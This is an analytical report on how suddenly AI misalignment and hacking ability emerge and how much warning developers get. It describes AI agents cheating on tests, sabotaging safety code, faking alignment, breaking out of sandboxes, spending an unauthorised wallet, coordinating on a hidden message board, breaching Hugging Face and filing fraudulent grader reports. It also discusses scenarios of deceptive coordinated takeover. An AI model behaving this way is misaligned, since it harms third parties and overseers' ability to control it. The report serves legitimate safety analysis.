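In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a set of open questions on subjects other than programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples stayed well behaved. The code was the same in both experiments, so the misalignment apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

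Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on one of these subjects. Each model answered 168 prompts, eight times each, from outside its subject. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

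These percentages describe models after training, so they don't show how suddenly the models changed. Turner and colleagues studied the timing by training only a tiny add-on that pushes the model's internal activity in a single direction. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found a phase transition, in which the model learns the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared both in the add-on's parameters and in how misaligned the model became when the researchers amplified the add-on.

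However, nobody amplifies the add-on in normal use. The same paper reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the behaviour changes substantially later than the gradient norm peaks. The gradient norm measures how strongly the training data pushes the parameters to change. So the model's behaviour does go through a transition, but only after a sharp change inside the model.

Another possible cause of the peak is unfamiliar training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions whether emergent misalignment is robust, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The gradient norm spiked at each switch, around steps 700 and 1,400, so a spike can occur whether or not the model is about to turn broadly harmful. The safe advice produced smaller gradients than the risky advice. The paper suggests that the model may resist becoming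 misaligned, and that this kind of misalignment may be only superficial. If so, a developer who noticed the change could probably undo it with more training.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether a finer measure would have shown emergent abilities coming, and the same question applies to misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses pairs of prewritten answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measures how much fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. Across the three models, the misaligned answer became relatively more likely in 149 of 150 comparisons in the main set of 50 pairs, and in 27 of 30 in a smaller set kept for checking. (The misaligned answers all came from the medical model, so the test may not be equally fair to the other two.) The researchers compared each model only before and after training. Measuring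 the same score every few training steps could show the preference drifting while misaligned answers were still too rare to notice.

### How cheating takes over a training run

Fine-tuning on bad advice is artificial, since no developer would do it on purpose. But a model can learn to cheat on its training tasks by accident, and Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those tricks worked.

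When the model learned to cheat, its scores on all the study's tests of misalignment rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to do what they tested for. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about appearing aligned while keeping other aims. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated nearly every time. Two models could therefore have the same skills and the same habit of cheating but differ greatly in how likely they are to do other harm.

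This transition was a change in behaviour, because the model attempted sabotage that it hadn't attempted before. But a steep rise in cheating needs no special cause, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a reward more common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explains that when a scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the cheat becomes more likely next time.

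Suppose a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds. Its cheating rate then follows the logistic curve from the worked example, reaching 3% after five rounds, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Someone who reads 50 attempts will probably find no cheating after the third round, but about 25 cases after the tenth. This rise matters to anyone who relies on the model, but a developer can catch the intermediate versions if it samples enough attempts.

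OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has since described a rise of this kind in a full-scale training run that contributed to an internal research model. Investigators who reviewed the records found that attempts to look for hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of the tools had become more frequent as the run went on. The training then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more frequent over a run that contributed to the model. OpenAI thinks this habit started in training where agents were meant to work together, and then spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

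### From the training run to the release

People outside a company don't usually see the middle of a training run, because the developer releases a version from near the end. A sudden change during training therefore doesn't necessarily produce a sudden change between releases.

Suppose sabotage always appears around training step 1,000, when its rate rises sharply from zero to 12%. If a developer trains three successive models for 1,500, 1,800 and 2,100 steps, all three will attempt sabotage 12% of the time. Each training run contained a sharp transition, but the rate doesn't change between releases. If the developer instead trains the models for 600, 800 and 1,200 steps, the rates are 0%, 0% and 12%, so the rate jumps at the third release. A model could also cross such a threshold because its new training tasks happen to be easy to cheat on, or because it has become capable enough to find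 an exploit that its predecessor missed.

Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model or retrain it if they find that it has gone wrong, which makes the released series look smoother than the training runs behind it. They can do this only for problems they detect. In Anthropic's study, standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer that tested such a model mostly through conversation would think it had fixed the problem, and the harmful behaviour would appear suddenly when customers used the model as an agent.

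AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one had noticeably stronger hacking skills. AISI concludes that capabilities can also jump between versions of the same model. Anyone who plots one point per model name will miss these jumps.

### Hacking ability across successive models

Hacking has perhaps the best public record of any dangerous capability. AISI estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, much as METR does for other work, but at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

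Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the faster trend, a model released in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, should have managed tasks of about 40 minutes. But AISI rates six tasks in its suite at eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

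A time horizon of eight hours would put Mythos Preview roughly 17 months ahead of the trend. That figure is very rough because it is based on only six tasks, and AISI has timed human experts on only some of them. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the tests can't show where the model would start to fail. Without the limit on text, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

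AISI's simulated attacks on company networks are harder. The table below covers the 32-step attack from the discussion of many-step tasks and a second attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

| Model | Finished the 32-step attack | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | no |
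| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The table shows hacking ability going from nothing to something in one jump. Some of the apparent jump comes from counting only completed attacks, since the first version of Mythos Preview completed only six more steps on average than Opus 4.6. The time horizons are less affected by this problem because they combine tasks of many lengths, and they also put Mythos Preview above the trend.

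AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The size of Mythos Preview might explain one unusual result, but GPT-5.5 came from another company and also exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview was only about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend in general capability. If its lead in hacking was anywhere near 17 months, hacking ability advanced much further in one step than general capability did. DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity allows for this because it covers only general capabilities, but that limit makes it less useful to someone defending a computer network.

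### The weaker record on propensity

It is much harder to find a series of successive models that took the same test of propensity. One possible substitute is METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Of those 21, one involves Opus 4.6, 13 involve Mythos Preview and 7 involve Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced shortly after Mythos Preview.

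These numbers count the cases that Anthropic chose to describe in enough detail for METR to include, so they don't show that the tendency to misbehave rose thirteenfold in one step and then fell by almost half in the next. Anthropic may have watched Mythos Preview more closely, used it more, or written more about it. METR's own tests supplied 18 of the 44 cases, but these were also chosen selectively. METR picked them as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating.

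The catalogue is more informative about how serious the behaviour had become. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to conceal this, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or report.

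True rates exist for some pairs of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5, the more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that propensity can fall while capability rises, which is a good reason not to infer one from a graph of the other.

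Propensity also depends heavily on the setting. After the Hugging Face breach, described below, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the computer systems around it during a hacking evaluation. The rate of such compromises can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Changing the setting may therefore affect the rate far more than changing the model. If a series of measurements doesn't hold the setting constant, a change in setting can look like a jump between models or hide a real one.

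### The incidents of 2026

At first sight, misbehaviour in actual use did appear suddenly. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June. The earliest was in January and the latest on 6 October.

In one June case, a government website blocked an internal model's request for data. The model got past the block and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to finish a task. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether this was ethical and then went ahead, the second after deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

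The number of published incidents depends on at least four things:

published incidents = tasks attempted × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed × share published

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 100,000 tasks in a month and misbehave in one of every 10,000, causing ten incidents. If the company notices a fifth of them and publishes half of those, the public learns of one. A few months later, the agents attempt 300,000 tasks in a month and misbehave at the same rate, causing 30 incidents. This time the company notices 60% of them and publishes all of those, so the public learns of 18. Published incidents have risen eighteenfold, although the rate of misbehaviour has not changed.

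All of these factors were changing in 2026. OpenAI set up its disclosure page only after the Hugging Face breach in July. The six cases it published in September were the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluations, and it found many of the May and June cases months after they happened. Any similar cases from 2025 might have left fewer traces or prompted less searching.

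The small number of cases after June is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and paused some training. It also paused internal use of a new model built for long-running tasks after incidents with it. Agents that can't reach outside websites can't misbehave on them, however inclined they are to do so. The cluster may therefore have started partly because OpenAI's records improved, and ended partly because the agents lost their access.

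It is unclear even what counts as one incident. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum since mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the edits because they were similar to cases it had already shared. The edits could count as one incident, as thousands, or as none, which is how OpenAI first counted them in public. OpenAI has since said it is past time to define its standards for when and how it shares such incidents.

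User reports provide evidence that doesn't depend on company disclosure. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by AISI, collects cases that people post on the social network X. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. An earlier search of more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many as the first, a doubling about every two months. Together, these figures suggest that cases were already growing fast before the summer.

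But they also count posts, and people post more when they use agents more and when the subject is in the news. The Hugging Face breach became public in the second half of July, which may have led people to look for similar behaviour in their own agents and report it. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tasks agents attempted would remove at least the effect of increased use. Without that rate, we can say that people encountered more misbehaviour in 2026, but not that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave. The distinction matters less for the total harm done, because ten times as many agents misbehaving at the same rate do about ten times as much damage.

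### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at hacking. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found, and says an internal model was the main cause.

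METR's independent investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made for themselves without permission.

Opinions differ on whether the Hugging Face breach was a sudden development. The blog essay *The Hugging Face Incident* describes it as, in some sense, a natural outgrowth of what everyone already knew. AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years, and they had recently become as good at hacking as the best people. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* emphasises a threshold in ability. On this account, the model had to find weaknesses by itself and combine them into a complete attack.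 Among public models only Mythos could really do this, so a slightly weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would not have managed the breach.

These accounts are compatible. A model does little damage if it is inclined to cheat but can't break out, or if it can break out but isn't inclined to. If the inclination and the ability both rise gradually, the harm can stay near zero until they are high enough in the same model, and then appear in full. The July breach also depended on access. OpenAI ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than its customers' systems have, and without the monitoring it used elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

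Communication between agents probably made the rise in harm steeper. Suppose an escape takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them escapes is about 0.12%. If they share what they find, the group will almost certainly make all three discoveries and escape. These numbers are invented, and real agents don't work independently like this. But the example shows how leaving notes for other agents, a habit that looks minor in a single agent, could make an unlikely escape almost certain without any agent becoming more skilled.

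The behaviour also depended on the tasks. The main hacking test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. A test made up of problems the model could solve honestly would have shown much less of this behaviour. The agents that drove the incident were using an extremely large amount of reasoning, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating and gained nothing from the intrusion, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method.

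The agents also behaved differently from one another. Some read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and left. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Others had doubts at first but carried on when another agent told them to. Because the propensity varied this much among agents in the same incident, it looks more like a matter of degree than something an agent either has or lacks. A test with only a handful of runs could also easily have included only agents that refused.

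According to OpenAI's records, the incident built up over two months. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which cleared the message board. Within days the agents had made a new one, and by 12 July they had broad access to Hugging Face's servers. The public learned of the attack on 16 July and of OpenAI's part in it on 21 July. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a graph of OpenAI's released models would not include it.

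## How much warning would earlier systems give?

OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised note two months before they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't act on it in time to prevent the attack. Developers can get such warnings from real events, when a system does something harmful that people survive, or from tests, when a system shows an ability that they expect to come before a dangerous one. Either kind is useful only if people can notice it, understand it and finish responding before a more dangerous system arrives.

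### Precursor capabilities and safety buffers

A precursor capability is a weaker ability that developers expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, a developer worried about AI systems that can take over a company's network could test whether its models can complete half the steps of such an attack. As long as none can, the developer assumes it can safely build somewhat larger models. The safety buffer is the gap between the level of capability that triggers a response and the level that is dangerous.

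*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes three possibilities for how much warning earlier systems would give. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about continuous takeoff.) The table illustrates them with a hypothetical developer that tests its models each time effective compute quadruples, at 1, 4, 16 and 64 units.

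| Case | Precursor appears at | Danger begins at | First test that finds the precursor | Growth left before danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in time | 3 units | 40 units | 4 units | tenfold |
| Gap smaller than expected | 5 units | 12 units | 16 units | none |
| No earlier precursor | 12 units | 12 units | 16 units | none |

More frequent tests would help when the gap is smaller than expected. If the developer tested at every doubling, it would find the precursor at 8 units and could still increase compute by half before reaching the dangerous ability. But no testing schedule would help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrived together. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if a third factor caused both, such as a better method of getting a model to use what it already knows.

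The criticism that precursor testing rests on unjustifiable assumptions seems too strong for harmful tasks with many steps, where partial success tends to come first. In AISI's 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 typically got halfway about two months before Claude Mythos Preview finished it, so there was a precursor, but it gave little warning. The criticism is more convincing for propensity to misbehave, because nobody knows which minor misbehaviour, if any, reliably comes before a major one.

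### The response-time condition

A warning is useful if

time from trigger to danger > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

The trigger here is the moment when the precursor appears, which may be well before anybody finds it.

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, so a precursor can go unnoticed for up to three months before the next round begins. The tests take one month, managers take another month to decide what to do, and engineers need five months to build stronger safeguards. The whole response takes seven to ten months. If the danger begins after a tenfold increase in effective compute, the time available depends on the pace of development.

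| Pace of effective compute | Time from trigger to danger | Longest response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 12 months | 10 months | at least 2 months to spare |
| Hundredfold a year | 6 months | 10 months | 1 to 4 months late |
| A jump, with no gap | 0 months | 10 months | 7 to 10 months late |

At the hundredfold pace, testing every month would shorten the longest response to eight months, which is still too long. If engineers instead did enough work in advance to finish the safeguards in two months, the longest response would take seven months. The developer would be ready in time only by doing both, which would shorten the longest response to five months.

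Alternatively, the developer could stop building more capable models once it decided that the warning was real. It would decide within five months, even if it tested only every three months, and the engineers could then take as long as they needed to build safeguards. A developer willing to stop therefore needs a much smaller buffer than one that intends to build safeguards while it continues. However, stopping protects people only from that developer's own models, and only if its existing models are safe.

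### What a clean test can miss

Detecting a precursor can take much longer than the interval between tests, because a model may have an ability that the tests don't bring out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one kind. With better tools and a better procedure from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer that had set its trigger at 50% would have thought from the first result that the model was far below it.

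A test can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. This matters less for misuse, since evaluators only need to be better than criminals at getting harmful work out of a model. But a misaligned AI system might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered, or deliberately do badly on the tests. Developers can get a model to show what it can do by training it on examples of a task, but this doesn't work for kinds of attack that no human has thought of.

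Tests can also become too easy. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic therefore based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this was because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once every new model passes a precursor test, the test can't show how much of the buffer is left.

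### Testing intervals in company frameworks

Developers can build step size into their safety rules by requiring new tests whenever effective compute has grown by a certain factor. Anthropic used to do this. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, from October 2024 the policy required a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The previous version also called for a sixfold safety buffer.

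Suppose a developer follows both rules, and a precursor appears just after a round of tests. The developer finds it after effective compute has grown fourfold, and the danger begins after sixfold growth, which is 1.5 times the level at discovery. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the developer has only about two months to decide and respond, so the rules work mainly for a developer that is prepared to stop.

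A fourfold increase is also a large step if the danger rises steeply. In the worked example, one such step could raise harmfulness by 0.91 on the steep curve, but by at most 0.15 on the gentle one.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 because it couldn't establish one reliably. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to show one, and that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic was relying on smooth improvement partly because it couldn't measure the size of the buffer.

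At the same time, it lengthened the testing interval for improvements from later training from three months to six. Under the shorter interval, teams had to prioritise frequent tests over better ones, and they finished the latest round three days late. The longer interval can delay the discovery of a precursor by up to three months, but a rushed test might miss it.

The current version of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no fixed compute interval. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any publicly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Step size still matters under these rules, but Anthropic decides which steps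 are significant. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be long after the model acquired the relevant ability.

One of the policy's thresholds depends on how fast AI improves rather than on a particular ability. Anthropic considers this threshold met if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, or are expected to, and if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the speedup. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

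On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It explained that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Forecasting is a sensible way to get an earlier warning, since it can be done before a dangerous model exists. But the warning may still have been late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise this, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double.

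OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its rules on what a model can do rather than on how much compute went into it. It covers several categories of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical ones, and has a High level with a Critical level above it. A model that reaches High is therefore a warning that a later one might reach Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI combines automated tests with in-depth reviews but has reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European Union's AI Act, does use legal compute thresholds.

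Under such a system, a developer can detect a dangerous capability and decide what to do quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI slowed the model's release, according to Axios. The announcement doesn't show how long Astra had been this capable before the tests.

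Google has added explicit warning levels, called "tracked" levels, below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the tracked and critical levels for these weapons, and considers whether the model might have recognised the tests or deliberately done badly on them. The amount of warning a tracked level gives depends on how far it is below the critical level and how fast models cross the gap.

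The frameworks also don't commit developers to stopping. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which it pursues once it meets the automated research threshold, are not hard commitments. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Otherwise it may choose to continue, and the warning would then have to cover all the time it needs to build safeguards.

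Safeguards can also fail for a long time before anybody notices. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months. A developer relying on those filters to make its next model safe would have wrongly believed it was protected for almost as long as the entire buffer in the slow example.

### Would misaligned systems give a warning?

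Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, so the first sign of a danger they missed may be a harmful but survivable event. Misuse will probably produce such warnings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale biological or hacking misuse before any large-scale misuse, at least when a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. Criminals vary in skill and patience and have no reason to wait for one another, so small attempts will probably come first.

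Misaligned AI systems might have such a reason. When GPT-3 was still new, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated whether similarity between AI systems could prevent warning shots even if capabilities grew gradually.

Hubinger expected the first advanced systems to be much alike in whether they were aligned, and so expected no warning shot for deception by default. Developers would copy the same model many times, adapt it for new purposes and reuse the same training process. A misaligned model that helped to build its successors could also pass on its aims. If the first advanced model was deceptive and its developer missed this, all these systems might wait for a good opportunity and act together, leaving people no chance to recover.

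Shah replied that this argument assumes a jump in AI systems' combined ability, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. If that ability grew gradually, they would manage smaller deceptions first. An AI system might, for instance, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Humans, similarly, don't wait until they can take over the world before they deceive one another.

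Shah listed several other ways a warning could arise. An incompetent system might do something obviously bad, or a misaligned one might carry out a poor plan and get caught. A capable system about to be replaced might try a plan it expected to fail. Researchers might demonstrate that a system was misaligned, or another AI system might expose it. Shah thought similarity between systems made only exposure by another AI system less likely. Hubinger answered that similar systems could coordinate too well to be caught easily, and would have less reason to resist replacement by a successor with the same aims.

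Another participant explained how warnings could disappear even if every ability grew gradually. If AI systems became good at deceiving people and judging their chances of success before they were able to take over, they could wait until they were likely to win. Similarly, a ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny despite months of growing discontent, because the crew keep quiet until they are strong enough. Shah accepted this argument for takeover attempts, but thought it had little bearing on whether people would see lesser harms first.

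Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as a warning shot. Hubinger meant obvious real-world harm from a model in use, whereas Shah also counted laboratory findings that could create agreement among experts. Shah then gave rough probabilities for warnings of different strengths, assuming no jump and no solution to the problem before systems could do that much harm.

| Warning | Shah's probability |
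|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly bad publicity or lost trust | 95% |
| Conduct comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

On these figures, weak warnings are very likely, but the strongest kind is not. That is a problem if weak warnings make institutions only moderately more careful, as the other participant expected. Shah thought weak warnings could still produce a major increase in caution.

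The incidents of 2026 support Shah's view that weak warnings would come. They don't refute Hubinger, because he was concerned with systems that patiently conceal long-term aims, whereas the agents in those incidents were mostly trying to finish tasks or pass tests. But some agents in the Hugging Face breach left while others carried on, which is some evidence against the idea that similar systems will either all turn on people or all behave well.

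Similarity among AI systems could therefore remove the strongest warnings even without a sudden jump in harmfulness, but only if the systems learn to conceal their aims and judge their chances of success before they can do serious damage. If they learn these skills later, or unevenly, some will probably make visible mistakes.

### Deciding in advance what counts

People also have to recognise a warning when they get one. The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot often mean only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. After any event short of disaster, they can conclude either that it was a narrow escape or that the danger was exaggerated.

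Gwern gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. Many people found this funny because Sydney plainly couldn't carry out its threats. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch, and people got used to it. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier faults that everyone had learned to ignore because they caused no immediate harm, a pattern safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance.

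This is a serious objection to waiting for a warning shot, but people can avoid the circularity by deciding beforehand what will count as a warning. The shop owner could decide to disconnect the main account if the assistant makes a payment of any size without asking. If it then pays $12 for printer paper without permission, the owner doesn't have to decide whether this is alarming or a harmless bug.

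Some people who work on AI safety made a similar case for preparation in 2026. They argued that warning shots had become more likely than early writers assumed, because AI systems are replaced often and have uneven abilities, which could lead a misaligned system to act too early and fail. Such an event could easily be ambiguous, and governments might respond well or badly. If companies and governments agree on a response before they know whose model will be involved, panic and self-interest should influence them less. A real event may also persuade governments that are reluctant to regulate a hypothetical danger.

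Such preparation has risks. Researchers who expect a warning shot to change policy may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence, or even manufacture an incident. Each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. Critics also doubt that politicians will respond to anything less than many deaths or large economic losses. Even so, preparation shortens the time a developer needs to decide and respond, which is useful even if not everyone is persuaded.

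A rule set in advance helps only if people keep to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, AI companies will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He would prefer them to honour it anyway. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in July 2026, saying it was trying to define more precisely when dramatic recursive self-improvement begins. But in November it declared that it had met the threshold, which counts somewhat against the prediction.

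Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Such a pause gives people more time to prepare for misuse, but protects them less from a misaligned model that the company is already using internally.

### Warning under slow change, fast change and jumps

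Early warning is most valuable when harmfulness rises slowly and continuously. A developer can find a precursor, study it and build safeguards for that specific problem. Developers can learn from a minor incident in the same way, because there is time to investigate it before the next model arrives. The main risk is that people get used to the danger. If each model is only a little worse than the last and nothing terrible has happened, there may never be an obvious moment to stop, so a fixed threshold is particularly useful.

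Fast continuous change still gives warnings, but they are useful mainly as a signal to stop or to carry out existing plans. At the hundredfold pace in the worked example, a developer that began designing its safeguards after the trigger would miss the deadline even if it found the precursor at once. Clean test results also expire quickly. A test that justifies another fourfold increase in effective compute stays valid for about seven months at the tenfold pace, but less than four at the hundredfold pace. A company that publishes a risk report every six months could be relying on a result that had expired two months earlier.

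If harmfulness jumps, testing earlier systems may give no warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Tests on the new system can still prevent misuse if the developer completes them before release. But if the new system is misaligned, the danger may begin during training or internal use, before anyone has finished testing it, and then only safeguards already in place can help.

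Clean results can even make a jump more dangerous, because developers may respond by relaxing their precautions. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that the next model is dangerous, and they test the current one for precursors. If the tests would find precursors in nine out of ten cases where the next model is dangerous, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would find them in only one in ten such cases, because most of the danger arrives in a jump, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Evaluators who assumed the higher detection rate when the lower one was correct would underestimate the chance about eightfold.

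## Does learning from one system make the next one safer?

Tests before release miss some failures, so developers also study how released systems go wrong and how people misuse them, and use what they learn to make the next system safer. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It works only if the next system is similar enough to the current one for the lessons to carry over, so people who expect sudden jumps tend to trust it less than people who expect gradual change.

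### OpenAI's argument from continuity

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the method on the view that the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world.

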